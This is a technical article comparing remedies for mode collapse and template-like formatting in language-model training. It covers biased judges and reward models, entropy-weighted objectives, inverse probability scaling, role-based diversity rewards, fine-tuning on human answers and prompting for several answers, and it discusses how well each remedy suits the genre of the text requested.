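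The remaining bias is large enough to spread the template. If we ignore ties, a fall from 0.68 to 0.49 means Claude chooses markdown in about 75 percent of pairs instead of 84 percent, which lowers the style bonus from 1.66 to 1.07. Suppose this average bonus applied to a genre where the reference model used the template 2 percent of the time. At β = 0.5, training would raise the template's share to 15 percent with the lower bonus, instead of 36 percent with the higher one. At β = 0.1, the share would be over 99 percent with either bonus.

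*Judging the Judges* also recommends removing differences in formatting before judging, or telling judges to ignore them, but neither was among the strategies it tested. (Style control makes a similar correction to arena rankings, after people have voted.)

Zhou and colleagues generated worse answers with features that bias judges, such as attractive formatting, and retrained judges to prefer the better answers. They used reinforcement learning for judges that write out a verdict and, for reward models, contrastive learning, which pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

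If headings appear mainly in rejected answers, a judge could overcorrect and learn to penalise them everywhere, including in manuals. This may have happened to Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, which moved further from people's choices after training against added structure, although that change could have been chance.

ODIN (2024), an earlier method, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that measures quality independently of length. It then uses only the quality output to train the chat model. This removes the bonus for length, but the quality output could still reward headings unless developers separated that preference too.

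### Asking whether the form suits the genre

Even if the judge had no preference about layout, optimising for it would only keep the reference model's existing habits, including any template the model had already picked up for letters from fine-tuning on assistants' answers.

Zhou and colleagues define bias so that a fair verdict depends only on how well an answer does its task. They count formatting among the attributes irrelevant to the task, so the ideal judge would ignore layout. That is reasonable for the arithmetic question they use as an illustration, but the layout of a condolence letter is part of the task, and a judge that ignores it misses a real fault.

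A judge that scores whether the form suits the genre can deduct points for headings in a letter but not in a manual. A general penalty on lists and headings lowers the margin by the same amount in every genre. The table compares the two remedies using the earlier example, in which the template earns 0.41 points in every genre and β is 0.05.

| Share of answers in the template | Reference model | No deduction | 0.3 in every genre | 0.5 in every genre | 0.5 except in instructions |
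|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly instructions | 60% | over 99% | 93% | 18% | over 99% |
| News report | 5% | 99% | 30% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Condolence letter | 2% | 99% | 14% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Short story | 1% | 97% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A general deduction of 0.3 is too small to protect news reports, and one of 0.5 removes useful headings from most of the instructions. A deduction that exactly cancelled the bonus would restore the reference model's shares, but an error of 0.1 would multiply or divide the odds of using headings by 7.4. A wider range of general deductions can work if the scorer already distinguishes between genres. In the earlier three-genre example, where the margins were 1, 0.7 and 0.2, any general deduction between 0.7 and 1 would leave a positive margin only for instructions.

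None of the studies discussed here trains a model against a judge of genre fit or tests such a judge's accuracy. GPT-4o's preference for prose in creative writing may not be a judgment about genre, because *Judging the Judges* found that the model also slightly preferred prose for coding (−0.15), where people might well want structure. The study gives scores by topic only for the plain prompt, so we can't tell whether step-by-step reasoning reduced an unhelpful preference in stories or a helpful one in maths.

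If a judge of genre fit scores the most conventional letter as the most suitable, training will produce letters that are recognisable as letters but all resemble one another, which is also the effect of typicality bias. The judge would have to accept any form that suits the occasion, rather than reward closeness to a standard example.

### Giving variety its own weight

Three remedies change what training maximises. Slocum and colleagues propose one called Soft Preference Learning, which gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the reward for varied output and the pull towards the reference model. Training maximises

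average score + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy,

where the cross-entropy is the average of −log(reference probability) over the new model's answers. For any one prompt the best result is

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(β/α) × exp(score/α).

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary formula. A larger α weakens the effect of both the score and the reference model. At α = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split even when β is small, if the reference model used both forms equally.

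The result is the ordinary optimum with every answer's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. This resembles raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. But temperature acts on one token at a time, so one odd word can spoil the rest of the text. Soft Preference Learning acts on whole answers and, at its optimum, never changes which of two answers is more probable.

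Slocum and colleagues tested the new method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model, pairing each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. On all nine pairings, the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature. It also beat every other sampling method they tried on six of the nine. At a temperature of 1.4, one of DPO's sample stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code. The new method's sample stories had different doctors and relatives, although one introduced an estranged brother in a muddled sentence.

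Raising α increased variety but lowered quality, and ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium maths problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method solved 10 percent more than DPO because its attempts differed more.

This is fairly clean evidence for the second explanation, that maximising a score narrows output. Variety rose when entropy carried more weight, even though the data and the starting model stayed the same. But the researchers measured variety only among 16 answers to the same prompt, and the formula suggests that genre fit could get worse.

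Take the condolence letters again, treating the template and plain paragraphs as two possible answers. With the usual bonus and β = 0.05, ordinary training puts 99 percent of letters in the template. Raising α to 0.5 lowers this to 60 percent, and no value of α brings it below half. With a scorer that has no preference, ordinary training would leave the template at 2 percent, but α = 0.5 would raise it to 40 percent. More weight on entropy helps every rare form, including those that are rare for good reason. (In practice the method acts on individual texts, so the shares would also depend on how many different texts each form allows.)

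### Paying more for rare outcomes

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling to counter the feedback loop in which common answers become more common. The method divides each answer's reward by the probability of its outcome. If one correct outcome appears in eight of sixteen samples and another in two, each sample of the rarer outcome receives four times as much reward. This cancels the advantage the loop gives common outcomes, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. In practice, the method estimates each probability from the sampled group and sets a minimum for the estimate, so that a very rare outcome can't receive an enormous reward.

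The paper tested it on problems with a known set of valid answers and measured what share of those answers the trained model found.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Rebuilding 3D structures from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a search for drug-like molecules, it also found 7,371 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the standard method, so the extra variety on these tasks consisted of good answers. However, the gains depended on the settings. On the causal task, with the same minimum probability, it found 43.9 percent of the valid answers using groups of 16 samples but only 25.6 percent using groups of 32.

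The remedy's success supports the idea that ordinary training favours common outcomes because they are common. It doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because the remedy also changes the goal from maximising average reward to giving each outcome a probability in proportion to its reward. That goal could work badly for writing, where poor texts still earn some reward. If ten good outcomes earn 1 each and 990 poor ones earn 0.1 each, the poor ones together receive 91 percent of the probability.

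The method also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome, and prose has no obvious one. If slight differences in wording make each of sixteen letters a separate outcome, every outcome has the same estimated frequency. All the rewards then grow by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the method has no effect on training. Developers could instead treat each layout as an outcome, but if the scorer rated the template and plain paragraphs equally, training would push both manuals and letters towards using each layout half the time.

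### Rewarding answers for being different

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) scores answers in groups, which changes the scorer's input as well as the objective. Its method, MoDA, has one model answer the same request in six roles, named "role 1" to "role 6". Each answer earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. MoDA also penalises excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.

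An answer gets the bonus for difference only if its quality passes a threshold for that prompt. To set the threshold, MoDA scores five answers from the reference model, takes the lowest score, and adds a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. If those five scores are spread evenly around their average, any fraction below one puts the threshold below the average. An answer can then be worse than a typical one from the reference model and still earn the bonus.

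The table gives embedding distance and quality for Qwen3-8B before and after training. In the first three rows, the model's written reasoning is switched off. Quality scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (creative prompts) | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
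| PreScience (new research papers) | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |

Variety rose on every task, but quality rose only on the first. On a fourth set, open-ended chat requests, distance increased from 0.132 to 0.482 without reasoning and from 0.136 to 0.909 with it. A distance of 0.909 means answers to the same request have almost nothing in common, although they should at least share its subject. The paper's quality figure for this set is accuracy on seven general tests of maths, knowledge and instruction following, which rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent without reasoning. This accuracy doesn't show how good the chat answers were.

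In comparison runs, telling the untrained model to take different roles gave less variety than the full method, and training the roles for quality alone reduced variety further. Rewarding difference alone gave the most variety but ruined accuracy when the model used its roles. These results fit the argument that a scorer must compare answers with one another to reward variety.

Answers can become more varied in content while following the template more closely. When asked for one well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in six answers, all written in plain sentences. The trained model named six different books (four with titles that mention night), but five of its six answers gave their reasons under labels such as "Cultural Impact". This is a single example chosen for display, but the bonus depends on how much answers differ in meaning, so it does little to reward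 varied layouts and nothing to reward layouts that suit the genre.

The variety also appears only when a request includes a role number. Otherwise, the model answers in one standard way. That is useful for factual questions, but it also means that someone who asks for one condolence letter gets it in the standard style.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

If the template comes from the examples a model imitated, better examples should remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested whether ordinary SFT on human answers makes a model's answers as varied as people's. It measured the probability that two independent answers to a question are the same, and divided the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

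The paper fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a respondent's demographic group. Three began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level, though. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to it, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training on one survey before recovering.

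Some models began with too much variety. On programming problems, where the paper compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches, median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four models towards 1, the human level. A remedy that always increases variety would have moved the Qwen models further from that level.

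A model can match a group's amount of variety and still give different answers. If a group says yes 70 percent of the time and a model says no 70 percent of the time, two random answers from either one have a 58 percent chance of agreeing. The paper therefore checks separately how well the distributions of survey answers match.

It also proves that the model's chance of a match differs from the human chance by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence of the model from the human distribution. The same proof works for two different prompts, so it applies across genres. If the divergence is at most ε for both letters and news reports, the chance that the model's letter and report share a layout is within √ε of the human figure.

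However, this guarantee is too weak to be useful for whole texts. The divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token in a 400-token letter gives a total of 4. The limit on the gap is then 2, but a probability can't change by more than 1 anyway, so the limit rules out nothing. The paper's experiments used surveys, code and two artificial languages, so testing whether fine-tuning restores the differences between genres would require an experiment with actual letters and reports.

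Its results show that mode collapse can be reversed, at least for short answers and small models. They give weaker support to the idea that the original training data caused the collapse, because enough human examples could also correct a collapse caused by a scorer. Later training can also undo the recovered variety, as DPO did in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can't change a model's weights, so if a different prompt brings back variety, the model could still produce it but had stopped doing so by default. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with typicality bias, the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. The model might give one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25, and a program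 then picks a joke at random in those proportions. Asking for a single joke usually produces the model's most likely one, but a list of five has to include others.

Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with its own plain request for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4 percent of the possible answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 89.3 percent for Verbalized Sampling. With GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8 and 77.6 percent. The two prompts also differed in the wording and placement of the request. Adding probabilities to the paper's own prompt raised coverage with 100 answers by 1.4 points for Llama and lowered it by 5.7 for GPT-4o.

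Either version could produce five different condolence letters that all have headings. Instructions about layout address fit more directly. A developer can tell a model to use numbered steps for procedures and ordinary paragraphs for letters, and a user can ask for a plain letter. These instructions should work as long as the model can still follow them, but they don't remove the cause.

### Comparing the remedies

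Most of these studies measured variety only among answers to the same prompt, and the two on judges didn't train a writing model. None measured fit across genres, so the last column of the table contains predictions based on the arguments above.

| Remedy | Cause addressed | Variety within a prompt | Quality | Likely effect on genre fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning by the judge | Scorer | Not measured | Claude agreed with people more often | Small, because a bonus remains |
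| Training judges against bias | Scorer | Not measured | Judging accuracy largely kept | Preserves the starting habits at best |
| Separate weight for entropy | Maximisation | Higher | Falls as the weight rises | May spread unsuitable forms |
| Inverse probability scaling | Maximisation | 2.7 to 6.4 times as many valid answers found | More high-scoring molecules; prose not tested | None, unless layouts count as outcomes |
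| Numbered roles | Maximisation | Higher | Better on some tasks, worse on others | None |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Data | Close to human on surveys | Judged by closeness to people | Good, if the examples cover each genre |
| Asking for several answers | Prompt | Higher, with or without probabilities | Not compared | None, unless the prompt specifies a layout |

Researchers could begin to fill this gap without training new models. Slocum and colleagues generated 16 answers to each of 500 requests, and *Forty Shades of Blue* also sampled repeatedly from many prompts. Counting the headings in such answers for each kind of text requested, before and after the remedy, would show whether models that give more varied answers also choose their layout to suit the request.
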